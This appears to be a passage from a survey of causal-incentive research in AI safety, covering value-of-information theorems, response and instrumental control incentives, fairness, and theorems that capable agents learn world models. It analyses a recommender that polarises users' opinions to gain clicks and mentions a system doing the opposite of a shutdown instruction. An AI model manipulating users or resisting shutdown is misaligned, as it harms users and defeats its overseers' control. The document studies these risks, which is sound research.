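Suppose two friends want to meet, and each picks one of two cafés without talking to the other. Both have read the same newspaper headline, which has nothing to do with either café. The d-separation test keeps the arrows from the headline to both choices because, as far as the graph shows, each friend might use the headline to predict where the other will go. But they don't need it, since they could have agreed on a café beforehand. Theorem 2 removes both arrows at once by extending the soundness argument for a single decision. The average reward over all headlines can't be higher than the average after the most favourable headline, so both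 friends can act as if they had read that one.

Such deletions can make others possible. In Lee and Bareinboim's main example, one decision can depend on contexts *C*₁ and *C*₂, and another on *C*₃. They first fix *C*₃ at its most favourable value. The second decision then has no varying input, so its best choice is a constant. With both of these fixed, the most favourable value of *C*₂ depends only on *C*₁. The first decision therefore needs only *C*₁, and *C*₂ and *C*₃ are useless.

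In outline, Theorem 2 has four conditions:

1. Given the decisions in the group and the contexts they keep, the reward is independent of the rules behind those decisions.
2. Each kept context is independent of earlier rules, of earlier discarded contexts and of certain hidden variables, given the earlier decisions and kept contexts.
3. The variables have an order that places everything a decision depends on before it and everything it affects after it.
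4. The kept contexts are enough to determine which values the agent should act as if it had seen for the discarded ones.

The test for independence is stronger than ordinary d-separation. There is always a deterministic optimal policy, and under that policy a decision's contexts together determine the decision, which can block further paths. The discarded contexts are useless if all four conditions hold, but if any condition fails, the theorem does not establish whether they have value.

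### Which conditions are necessary?

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) considers a very small graph that none of these results had covered. The agent sees a fair coin when it makes decision *D*₁, and sees only *D*₁ when it makes decision *D*₂. The reward is 1 if *D*₂ matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can get a reward of 1 by copying the coin at *D*₁ and copying *D*₁ at *D*₂. If it can't see *D*₁ at *D*₂, it has to guess and gets 0.5 on average, so remembering the earlier decision is worth 0.5.

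The theorem for soluble graphs doesn't apply here. The observation *D*₁ is a decision, and the graph is insoluble because the rule at *D*₁ could just as well be to report the opposite of the coin, and whoever decides at *D*₂ would have to know this to reverse it. Unlike Monday's restaurant, *D*₁ also carries information about the coin, which is not observed at *D*₂. Theorem 2 cannot rule the observation out either, because its first condition fails. Someone who knows the rule at *D*₂ and the choice made there may be able to infer *D*₁, and from that learn about the coin.

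Carey and colleagues extended this example to a large class of graphs. Their theorem assumes that every decision can affect the reward, that every observation passes the single-decision test, and that Theorem 2's first condition fails for every observation. They express this failure as a path that stays open even given all the other decisions and their observations. Under these assumptions, each observation, including any that is a past decision, is material in some model with that graph.

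The criterion requires the failure for every observation, even though the aim is to show that one of them matters, because the proof again has to make it worthwhile for later decisions to pass signals on. That is possible only if their own observations can be valuable too.

Insoluble graphs also give an agent new ways to do without an observation. Suppose that at decision *D* the agent has to match a hidden coin *S*, and observes an independent coin *X* and the choice made at an intermediate decision *M*. At *M*, the agent observes *X* and the exclusive-or of *X* and *S*. In the single-decision construction, the exclusive-or is useless without *X*. But here the agent can decode *S* at *M* and pass it to *D* in a single bit, so it no longer needs to observe *X* at *D*.

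Carey and colleagues block this route by hiding two bits in *S*. *M* sees *X* and the bit at the position *X* points to, but can still send only one bit. The agent earns 1 if *D* names a position in *S* and the correct bit there. It can always earn this by taking the position from *X* and the bit from *M*, but without *X* it averages at most 0.75. For longer paths, each hidden string needs a position for every value of the previous one, so the lengths grow as *k*, 2ᵏ, 2 to the power 2ᵏ and so on.

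There is still no complete test for when an agent can safely forget its own past decisions. Nobody has proved whether Theorem 2 is complete. Carey and colleagues proved that its first condition is necessary within their class of graphs, but not that the other three are. The theorem also doesn't cover graphs in which the first condition holds for some observations and fails for others.

They also describe where their method fails. In one graph, *D* can read the observation's value from another variable, which must carry it for a second task. They add a little noise to this variable and make the main task worth ten times as much as the second. The agent then averages 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it, so the observation is material.

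Two further decisions, both visible to *D*, are enough to defeat this repair. The agent can send an arbitrary bit at one of them and the exclusive-or of that bit and the missing observation at the other. At *D*, it can then recover the observation by comparing the two, and so earn the maximum of 11 without seeing the observation directly. A cleverer construction might still make the observation material in some model with this graph. If no construction can, the graph could be a counterexample to the completeness of Theorem 2.

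### Reception

Van Merwijk and colleagues published their paper in AAAI's track on reasoning under uncertainty, so their reviewers probably knew the older research on influence diagrams. Carey and colleagues published the follow-up in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a general machine-learning journal. Both papers were therefore accepted at mainstream AI venues.

The authorship of the 2024 paper is stronger evidence, mainly because Lee had co-written the criterion it studies and, unlike the Oxford statistician Evans, was not Carey's supervisor.

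The paper also uses the terms of causal inference, with structural causal models and mixed policy scopes instead of the 2022 paper's influence diagrams. The long-term goal is to establish whether a theorem from Bareinboim's group is complete. The safety researchers thus moved towards the causal inference specialists' approach. The collaboration is not evidence that those specialists had started using the safety group's theorems in other work.

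A limited search up to October 2026, which did not cover textbooks or decision-analysis journals, found no outside use of either completeness theorem. It found only one later work that builds on the 2022 theorem, the 2024 paper, and Carey is an author of both papers.

*Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (2023) applies mixed policy scopes in a neighbouring area. It studies an agent that knows the causal graph but not the exact mechanisms, and experiments to find a good policy. In each round, the agent chooses a mixed policy scope and a policy within it, based on what it has observed so far. The paper builds on Lee and Bareinboim's framework, which they did not develop for AI safety. The completeness theorems could be useful in such work because they show when the graph alone cannot rule out any more observations.

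*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) devotes a section to mixed policies, including the choice of what to observe. The survey introduces newcomers to this framework, which two of its authors invented. Its introduction cites the older work on planning with influence diagrams by Shachter, by Lauritzen and Nilsson, and by Koller and Milch.

Game theorists have studied a closely related question. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) take a decision tree with fixed chance probabilities and ask by what factor extra information can raise the best attainable payoff when the payoffs are chosen to maximize that factor. The completeness theorems concern only whether the gain can be positive, and they let the probabilities vary too. In one of the paper's examples, a used car is equally likely to be good or bad,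 and the buyer can't tell which. An inspection can at most double the buyer's payoff, just as seeing how a coin landed doubles the expected reward for guessing it.

Berker and colleagues prove that, for a decision-maker who forgets nothing, the largest factor by which perfect information can multiply the payoff is always a whole number. Deciding whether this factor reaches a given size is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. For a decision-maker who forgets, the largest factor from restoring memory need not be a whole number, and the corresponding problem is believed to be even harder. Berker and colleagues mention AI safety among the applications of imperfect memory. In their review of related work, they discuss Shachter's research on influence diagrams but neither of the completeness papers.

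## New incentive concepts and their use in fairness research

Value of information covers what an agent would like to know before it acts. Safety researchers needed other concepts to predict what a system will respond to and what it will try to change. In a 2019 preprint, they paired value of information with value of control, but Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that both cover things outside an agent's reach. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if it can't make that happen, and a pilot would gain from knowing the altitude, even if the altimeter is beyond repair. They proposed two narrower concepts, which *Agent Incentives* presents as the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive.

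### Definitions and graphical criteria

Value of control, which Shachter wrote about in 1986, is the gain in maximum expected utility when the agent can choose a new function for some variable as well as its own policy. The new function can depend only on the variable's existing causes. Mr Jones gets an average utility of 7 when he waters his lawn according to the forecast. If he could make it rain every day, he would get 10, so controlling the weather is worth 3 to him. If he could redesign the forecast, he would make it always right and average 8, a gain of 1. He would gain nothing from controlling the newspaper's arrival.

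Shachter's graphical test required a directed path from the variable to a utility node. The newspaper passes this test, because Mr Jones sees it before he decides and his decision affects the lawn. *Agent Incentives* makes the test stricter by first deleting the arrow into the decision from every observation that fails the value-of-information criterion, which leaves a graph called the minimal reduction. A variable has positive value of control in at least one model exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from it to a utility node. The newspaper fails this test because, whatever function we give it, some optimal policy ignores it, and under that policy it cannot affect the utility.

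A policy responds to a variable if forcing the variable to some value would change the decision for at least one setting of the noise. The agent cannot revise its policy after the intervention. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. This is possible exactly when the graph's minimal reduction has a directed path from the variable to the decision. Mr Jones responds to the forecast and, through it, to the weather. To prove completeness, *Agent Incentives* builds a model in which such a path carries useful information to the decision, so an agent that failed to respond would lose utility.

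An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can influence a variable and that this influence matters to its utility. On a day with a dry forecast, Mr Jones waters the lawn and gets a utility of 6. Suppose he still pays for the water, but the grass takes the colour it would have had if he hadn't watered. It is then green only if it rains, which has a probability of 0.2, so his expected utility is 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2. The grass has an instrumental control incentive because the two utilities differ. In general, a variable has the incentive if, under every optimal policy, expected utility changes when we keep the agent's decision but give the variable the value it would have had under another decision.

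The new concept applies an existing quantity from causal inference, the natural indirect effect, to an optimal agent's decision. Judea Pearl defined this quantity in 2001 as the part of a cause's effect that passes through a given intermediate variable.

The graph permits an instrumental control incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change the variable or the variable cannot change the utility. If there is such a path, we can let the decision be 0 or 1 and have every later variable on the path copy the one before it. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If we set the variable to the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the utility falls to 0.

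For Mr Jones, the three concepts give different answers:

| Variable | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | yes | yes | no |
| Forecast | yes | yes | no |
| Newspaper | no | no | no |
| Grass | yes | no | yes |

### Grade prediction and counterfactual fairness

*Agent Incentives* gives a fairness example in which a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the university grade. Gender affects none of these, so it fails the value-of-information test, while the school passes. The minimal reduction therefore drops the arrow from gender to the predicted grade but keeps the path from race through the school, so the graph permits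 a response incentive on race but not on gender.

*Agent Incentives* connects this result to counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Let *a* be a person's sensitive attribute, such as race, and *o* everything the model observes about that person. Let *D*ₐ′ be the decision the model would have made if the attribute had been *a*′ instead. The model's policy is counterfactually fair if

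P(*D*ₐ′ = *d* | *o*, *a*) = P(*D* = *d* | *o*, *a*)

for every decision *d*, every pair of attributes *a* and *a*′, and every *o* that can occur with *a*. The change of attribute carries through the graph, so an applicant of another race might have attended another school.

The theorem is that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Suppose students from North School average 70 at university and those from South School average 60. The most accurate predictor outputs these averages. If race affects which school applicants attend, some applicants would have received a different prediction if they had been of another race. A predictor that added two points for men and subtracted two for women would also be counterfactually unfair, but it would be less accurate and therefore not optimal.

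Kusner and colleagues proved that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only with respect to its ancestors, meaning attributes from which a directed path leads to the decision. Race and gender are both ancestors of the predicted grade, so this graphical condition doesn't distinguish these cases. The ancestor test checks whether any policy could be unfair, including a bad predictor's. The response-incentive test is narrower because it checks whether the objective can make unfairness unavoidable for an optimal predictor. An engineer can use it to find the part of the design that rewards discrimination.

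The theorem is about all optimal policies together, because a single policy can respond to an attribute and still be fair. For example, a model could decide by tossing a coin and reverse the result for one group. Changing someone's group would then change the decision, but both groups would have the same chance of each decision, which is all the definition requires. If this policy is optimal, the two decisions must be equally good for each group, so another optimal policy ignores the group.

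The absence of a response incentive guarantees only that at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair. Training may still produce an unfair policy, either because it finds a different optimal policy or because it stops at one that is not optimal.

*Agent Incentives* suggests removing the high school from the model's inputs, which eliminates the response incentive on race. In this small graph, that leaves gender as the only input. Gender carries no information about grades, so the most accurate model predicts the same grade for everyone.

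The redesign also shows why value of information is a poor test for this kind of unfairness. When the model's inputs include the school, adding an applicant's race would not improve its predictions, yet every optimal policy can be unfair with respect to race. Once the school is hidden, adding race would improve the predictions, but the model cannot respond to race unless the designers overlooked a correlation that lets it do so.

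### Recommending content without changing the user

In the safety example in *Agent Incentives*, a system selects posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. It has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions. Every variable other than the decision can have value of control, including the original opinions, which the system cannot change. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a directed path from the decision to the reward, so only these can have an instrumental control incentive.

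Suppose users click on 30% of the posts in a balanced feed, which doesn't change their opinions. A polarising feed hardens their opinions and gets clicks on 50% of its posts, so the system chooses it. If their opinions had stayed the same, the polarising feed would have got only 35%. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions.

To remove the incentive, *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the reward. The prediction must exclude the effect of earlier posts, which designers might achieve by training the model on how often users click on each post when they see it alone. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues later grouped this remedy with several others as path-specific objectives, which reward an agent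 for its effects along some causal paths but not others.

With the numbers above, the new objective doesn't protect the user. The polarising feed still scores higher, at 35% against 30%, so the system still chooses it and hardens opinions, now as a side effect. The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects.

### Impact incentives and the 2025 revision

In June 2025 Carey and his co-authors revised the 2020 preprint under the title *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. A limited search up to October 2026 found no journal or conference publication. A draft with the same title is a chapter of Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, reported that the draft was under review in June 2024. The draft extends the theorems of *Agent Incentives* to sets of variables, moves value of control to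 an appendix, and adds material on side effects, intent and settings with several decisions.

Impact incentives cover the side effects. They are defined relative to a chosen baseline policy, measure of distance and threshold. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it further than the threshold from its value under the baseline, for some setting of the noise. In the recommender example, opinions have an impact incentive under both objectives when the balanced feed is the baseline.

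The graphical criterion is that the variable and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. If the variable is not downstream, no policy can move it. If no utility is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline. When both are downstream, we can copy the decision to each of them and reward the agent for choosing 1 when the baseline chooses 0. The criterion is sound and complete, but it excludes very little, because if an agent can affect its own utility, every other variable it can affect meets the criterion.

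Carey uses the distinction between the two incentives to choose between remedies. A path-specific objective suits designers who want to prevent deliberate manipulation but accept that users may change their opinions for other reasons. Designers who want opinions to stay near a known baseline can subtract an impact measure, a penalty that grows with the distance from it. In our example, a penalty of more than 20 percentage points of clicks would make the balanced feed the better choice under the original objective. The penalty also creates an instrumental control incentive, because it gives the system a reason to keep opinions at the baseline.

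The draft also compares these concepts with intent. In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner had defined intent by asking whether a worse policy would have done as well if the effect had been guaranteed. Carey and his co-authors add the reverse test, which asks whether the optimal policy would do as badly as a worse one if it lost the effect. Without its effect on opinions, the polarising feed would still get 35%, more than the balanced feed. By this second test, then, the system does not intend to change opinions, even though there is an instrumental control incentive on them. Both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as instrumental control incentives, so the graph alone cannot distinguish them.

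When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one can depend on what it does at another. Suppose a lock opens with the code 99. If the agent enters 9 first, it has a reason to control the second digit, but if it enters 8 first, the second digit no longer matters. The draft therefore distinguishes incentives that arise under all policies, some policies, all optimal policies or some optimal policies. The single-decision criteria remain sound for all four versions if one treats the other decisions as chance variables.

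### Unfairness that training introduces

*Agent Incentives* deals with one definition of fairness, but its approach of checking whether all optimal policies are unfair also works for other definitions. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to unfairness that a machine-learning system adds beyond what is in its training data. Its measure, introduced total variation, compares the disparity between groups in a model's predictions with the disparity in the true labels. The paper gives graphical conditions under which an objective may reward the model for making the disparity larger in its predictions than in the labels.

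An invented example shows how accurate prediction can do this. Two equally large groups of students, A and B, attend North and South School. Three quarters of group A go to North, and three quarters of group B go to South. North adds 10 points to a base grade of 60. Students in group B study longer, which adds 5 points at either school. Both groups therefore average 67.5, so the labels show no disparity.

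Now suppose the model's only input is the student's school. A quarter of North's students and three quarters of South's belong to group B, so the best predictions under squared error are 71.25 for North and 63.75 for South. The predictions average about 69.4 for group A and 65.6 for group B. This 3.75-point gap is absent from the labels and arises because the predictions reflect the advantage associated with school but not the one missing from the model's input.

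If the model also received the group as an input, its predictions would average 67.5 for both groups and the gap would disappear. The predictions would still violate counterfactual fairness, because individual predictions would depend on the group. Removing a disparity in averages is a different aim from making each decision independent of a sensitive attribute, and hiding the attribute can work against removing the disparity.

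Ashurst and colleagues also study "introduced" path-specific effects. Path-specific effects separate the routes by which an attribute affects a prediction. *Agent Incentives* had left an incentive criterion for them to future work. In his thesis, Carey illustrates the need for them with the alleged bias in admissions at Berkeley. The university rejected women more often than men, but women had often applied to departments that admitted fewer people. Silvia Chiappa, discussing the case in 2019, argued that the university had not acted unfairly where gender affected admission through choice of department. Counterfactual fairness counts this effect as unfair because it does not distinguish between paths.

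### Who used the concepts

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* appeared at AAAI under the keyword "Philosophy And Ethics Of AI". Carey and Everitt wrote it with Chiappa and Carolyn Ashurst, so it is partly a follow-up by the original group. Chiappa's participation is better evidence of interest from fairness research, since she had already published on path-specific fairness. But she also worked at DeepMind, like Everitt, and both she and Ashurst had given feedback on *Agent Incentives*.

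The applications listed in *Agent Incentives* also come from people connected to the paper. Everitt co-wrote several of them, and Shane Legg, another author of the paper, co-wrote one on learning a reward function online. Two others are by Michael Cohen and Koen Holtman, who appear in the paper's acknowledgements.

Research on recommender systems took the ideas somewhat further, though Carey names one of the researchers, Farquhar, as a collaborator. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a toy model and found that they reduced the rate at which a recommender changed users' preferences. The same year, Micah Carroll and colleagues worked on the practical problem that nobody can observe what a user would have clicked on if the recommender had never influenced them. They gave assumptions under which one can estimate this from gradual shifts in behaviour over long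 sequences of interaction.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) and Ashton and Franklin (2022) proposed using instrumental control incentives to describe and measure manipulation. None of these researchers wrote *Agent Incentives*, though manipulation by AI systems is itself a topic in AI safety, so they applied the concept outside the original team but not outside the field. The proposals adopt a definition, which is a more limited use of the paper than deriving a new result from one of its theorems.

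A 2023 paper on incentivised unfairness by Jørgensen and colleagues is the best candidate for outside use in fairness research among the works Carey names. Carey says it starts from the framework that *Agent Incentives* formalised, a structural causal model with decisions and utilities. Philip Dawid had proposed that kind of model in 2002, so use of the framework alone is weak evidence that fairness researchers needed the incentive theorems.

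Carey's list of follow-on work includes no paper in causal inference proper that relies on the criteria for response or instrumental control incentives. Most of the borrowing was by safety researchers, who built on Pearl's indirect effects, Dawid's models and Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness. The incentive concepts are even further from mechanism design, the part of game theory that studies how to set rules for self-interested agents. The main difficulty in mechanism design is that agents have private information, and *Agent Incentives* observes that the causal structure of an agent's environment is of little interest to most of that field.

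### Known graphs and unknown strengths

The criteria require a causal graph, and the answer can depend on how one draws it. Carey gives an example from the safety researcher Paul Christiano about a Q-learner. This is a program that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model the program as maximising reward, the next state of the world lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility and can have an instrumental control incentive. If we model it as maximising its own estimate, the next state is not on such a path and the incentive disappears, even though the program is the same and can do the same harm.

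An engineer cannot draw the graph without knowing which variables affect which. With abundant experimental data, an engineer may be able to measure fairness directly and not need a graphical test.

Even when the graph is right, meeting the criteria shows only that some model with that graph has the incentive, as with value of information, and not how strong the incentive is. The direction of a response can also matter more than whether there is one. An AI system ought to respond to a shutdown instruction, but a system that always did the opposite of what it was told would also be responding.

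Measuring an incentive's strength is difficult because the definitions of all three incentives in the thesis compare outcomes that cannot both occur. For an instrumental control incentive, the agent takes one decision while a variable behaves as if it had taken another. Experiments cannot reveal such combinations without untestable assumptions, which is why some causal inference researchers criticise such quantities. Carey thinks this matters little for ruling out an incentive from the graph, but estimating its size will require extra assumptions or new definitions. For impact incentives, he suggests comparing a variable's distributions under two policies, which experiments can measure.

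In the last chapter of his thesis, Carey says the concepts succeeded in organising ideas about AI safety, because they brought scattered worries about manipulation and reward tampering under one description. He calls their use in designing safe systems a partial success, and says that only a handful of later works tried to use them in practical experiments. He notes that most leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models, and that data on how users' preferences change can be expensive. Redesigning a system to remove an incentive might also make it perform worse.

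He recommends that future work start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. His chapter on shutdown follows this approach and identifies three conditions that together guarantee a system does not harm its overseer: the system obeys shutdown instructions, it behaves cautiously, and the overseer is vigilant enough to give the instruction when needed. Checking these conditions requires knowing how the system and the overseer respond, which the graph alone does not determine.

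## Theorems that capable agents must learn models of their environment

The incentive criteria in the previous section require a causal graph, which engineers often lack. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. An observer could in principle recover this model from the agent's choices. A similar 2025 theorem, also from Google DeepMind, covers agents that can pursue many different goals.

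Researchers had long disagreed about whether an agent needs a model of its environment to behave intelligently. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that it can do without one by reacting directly to what it senses. Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. By then engineers were building systems that handled many tasks without an explicit causal model, but these systems might have learned an implicit one.

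### What the agent must be able to do

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram that has one decision and one utility. They then change the environment by local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by fixing its value or turning every yes into a no. A mixture of interventions applies one of them at random, with given probabilities. The agent knows what has changed, including these probabilities, but can't practise in the new environment. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy there.

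The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The decision affects the utility directly, but not through any other variable. Classifying images fits this description, while most control and reinforcement learning tasks do not.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. This excludes the earlier example *U* = *X* + *D*, where *D* = 1 is always best.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it cannot observe.
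- The model includes every common cause of its variables, and the observer knows the list of variables and the utility function.

If the agent's regret is always zero, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. This holds in almost all models that meet the assumptions, so a model with randomly drawn probabilities and utilities has probability zero of being an exception. The exceptions are finely tuned, for example when a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. The completeness theorems in earlier sections are much weaker, since they show only that at least one model with a given graph has the property in question.

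### Reading a probability off a switching point

Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between her car and the train. Driving is 10 minutes faster than the train if the road is clear and 15 minutes slower if there is a jam. She must choose before seeing the traffic, and her choice doesn't affect it. An observer knows these figures and wants to learn how road works affect traffic, but can see only her choices.

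One morning she learns that a lottery will decide the conditions. The council will dig up the road with probability *q*, and otherwise the police will keep it clear. She drives if *q* is 0 and takes the train if *q* is 1. Her expected saving from driving changes linearly with *q*, so she switches at exactly one value of *q*.

The observer varies the odds and finds that she switches at *q* = 1/2, where driving and the train are equally good. If *A* is her expected saving from driving when there are road works, then ½*A* + ½ × 10 = 0, so *A* = −10. If *p* is the probability of a jam during road works, *A* also equals 10(1 − *p*) − 15*p*, or 10 − 25*p*. The observer concludes that *p* = 0.8.

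The same method works for a day with no road works and for an ordinary day. She would drive on both, so the alternative in the lottery has to be a guaranteed jam, which makes her prefer the train.

| Condition with probability *q* | Alternative | She switches at | Expected saving from driving | Probability of a jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road works | Clear road | 1/2 | −10 | 0.8 |
| No road works | Jam | 2/3 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
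| Ordinary day | Jam | 15/19 | 4 | 0.24 |

Road works raise the probability of a jam from 0.1 to 0.8, so they cause jams. If *r* is the share of ordinary days with road works, then 0.8*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*) = 0.24, which gives *r* = 0.2. The observer now has the complete causal model without having seen any road works or traffic.

Decision analysts have long measured people's beliefs in a similar way, by finding the odds at which someone is indifferent between two bets. Richens and Everitt showed that enough such measurements can recover a whole causal model. Their proof runs as follows:

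1. Take a variable that affects the utility directly and fix all the others. The switching point gives the variable's probabilities for those fixed values.
2. Change one of the fixed variables. If the probabilities change, draw an arrow from that variable to the one under study.
3. Move back to the causes just found. The probabilities already known show how each cause affects expected utility, so its own probabilities follow from a new switching point.
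4. Continue until no causes remain.

If a variable has more than two values, the proof first uses an intervention to merge them into two. Some variables matter only because they inform the decision, as a thermometer reading might. The proof handles such a variable by hiding the agent's other observations.

### Agents that make mistakes

A real agent won't switch at exactly the right point. If the commuter tolerates a loss of up to one minute, she could switch anywhere between *q* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.55 in the road works lottery, so the observer's estimate of the jam probability would lie between 0.73 and 0.89. If she tolerates only a tenth of a minute, the estimate would lie between 0.79 and 0.81.

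Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. The recovered graph may miss weak causal links, but every link it includes is real. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any of these interventions and any utility that depends on the modelled variables.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They let simulated agents lose up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention. The method still found the direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. These environments are tiny, and the observer must be able to intervene on variables that nobody can see. Richens and Everitt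 suggest a medical case in which doctors can cure two diseases but cannot observe them directly, and an observer studies how prescriptions for pain relief change after each cure.

### How the theorem relates to causal inference

Causal discovery is the task of finding a causal graph from data, usually by measuring the responses of many variables to interventions. According to the theorem, the response of a single variable, the agent's decision, can be enough.

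Richens and Everitt's result complements the causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard published in 2022. They showed that observing a system without intervening is almost never enough to answer every question about the effects of interventions. Richens and Everitt showed that knowing the best policy under every mixture of local interventions is almost always enough, at least for the variables that affect the utility.

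Their theorem also implies that when causal discovery from certain data is provably impossible, a machine learning program can't learn to adapt fully from that data either. Suppose a program learns from one hospital's records how often a disease and a symptom occur together. The same frequencies fit a graph in which the disease causes the symptom and one in which the symptom causes the disease. To adapt to any change in either variable, the program would have to know which graph is right, and it can't learn this from the records alone.

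In causal inference, Pearl and Bareinboim had already developed transportability, a theory of when findings carry over to a new setting. The theory assumes that all prior knowledge takes the form of a causal graph. Richens and Everitt object that a neural network could exploit other regularities, so using transportability to prove that every adaptable agent needs a causal model would assume the conclusion.

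Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem is arguably circular, because an agent that responds well to every intervention has already passed a test that covers every causal relation in its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of robustness tantamount to having a causal model, in a footnote that warns of circular reasoning in attempts to find world models inside neural networks. The 2024 theorem is still informative, because it shows how to extract the model and how the model's accuracy depends on the agent's regret. But its main assumption is very demanding, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to have learned only part of the model.

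### Agents that pursue many goals

The 2025 theorem varies the agent's goals instead of intervening on the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other. A world model here is an estimate of the probability *P* of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

The simplest goals are to reach a state, or take an action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can be combined into a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals it contains. A composite goal gives the agent a choice of sequences to complete. For example, a maintenance robot might be given the goal of either repairing a machine through a series of steps or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth *N* if, for every composite goal of depth at most *N*, its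 chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The proof again looks for a switching point. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with an unknown probability. We give a robot a choice of two tasks:

- Press the green button, then pull the lever *n* times and have the gate open at most *k* times.
- Press the red button, then pull the lever *n* times and have the gate open more than *k* times.

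The first button the robot presses shows which task it is attempting. As *k* rises, the green task becomes easier and the red one harder, and a perfect robot switches to green when *k* reaches the median number of openings. If the gate opens with probability 0.3 and *n* = 10 pulls, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and of at most three is 65%, so the robot switches at *k* = 3. The estimate of the gate's probability of opening is (*k* − ½)/*n*, or 0.25. With 100 pulls, the robot switches at *k* = 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

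Each pull adds two steps to the goal, one for reaching and pulling the lever and another for the result, so *n* pulls need a depth of *N* = 2*n* + 1. For an agent that may fail, the error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*N* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the gate, this guarantees an error of at most 0.145 with 10 pulls and 0.046 with 100, if the robot always does as well as possible. At a failure rate of one half, the bound for 100 pulls rises to 0.065. Quadrupling *N* − 1 halves the bound, so even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if its failure rate stays below some fixed level for long enough goals. When δ is small and *N* is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√*N* and one proportional to 1/*N*.

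Rare events are an exception. If the gate opens once in 1,000 pulls, the bound for 100 pulls is about 0.003, three times the true probability. An agent with limited goals can therefore be competent without learning about unlikely outcomes.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The simplified version compares a run of successes with a run of failures, instead of counting successes in any order. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

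With goals of up to 10 attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. With 50 attempts, it fell from 0.157 to 0.034. Going from 100 to 600 attempts hardly helped, reducing the error for the most experienced agents only from 0.032 to 0.031. By then most of the remaining error probably came from errors in what the agents had learned, since longer goals can't reveal knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

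Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. The average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal length that an agent could handle, as in the bound.

The agents planned with explicit world models, although the recovery procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent is known to have, but it does not test the more surprising case of an agent built without an explicit one.

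### What the 2025 theorem leaves out

An agent needs a world model only when its goals take several steps. An agent that cares only about the next step just needs to know which action is best. If two buttons open a door equally often, for example, pressing the first is optimal whether they work once in a hundred tries or 99 times. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot bound the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are optimal.

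The theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses one. Even a policy that was a huge table of goals and actions would contain that information. This is still more than was shown by the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that any good controller must model what it controls. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows that under strong assumptions the controller follows a deterministic policy, which could mean taking the same action in every state.

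The world model need not be fully causal either. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on in the same step. A robot can plan well without knowing which one switches on the other, but it needs to know this to predict what will happen if someone disconnects the lamp. Adapting to changed environments therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues reverses inverse reinforcement learning, since the observer knows the agent's goal and infers the environment. The observer must see the agent's policy for several goals. Similarly, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward only by seeing its best policy in several environments.

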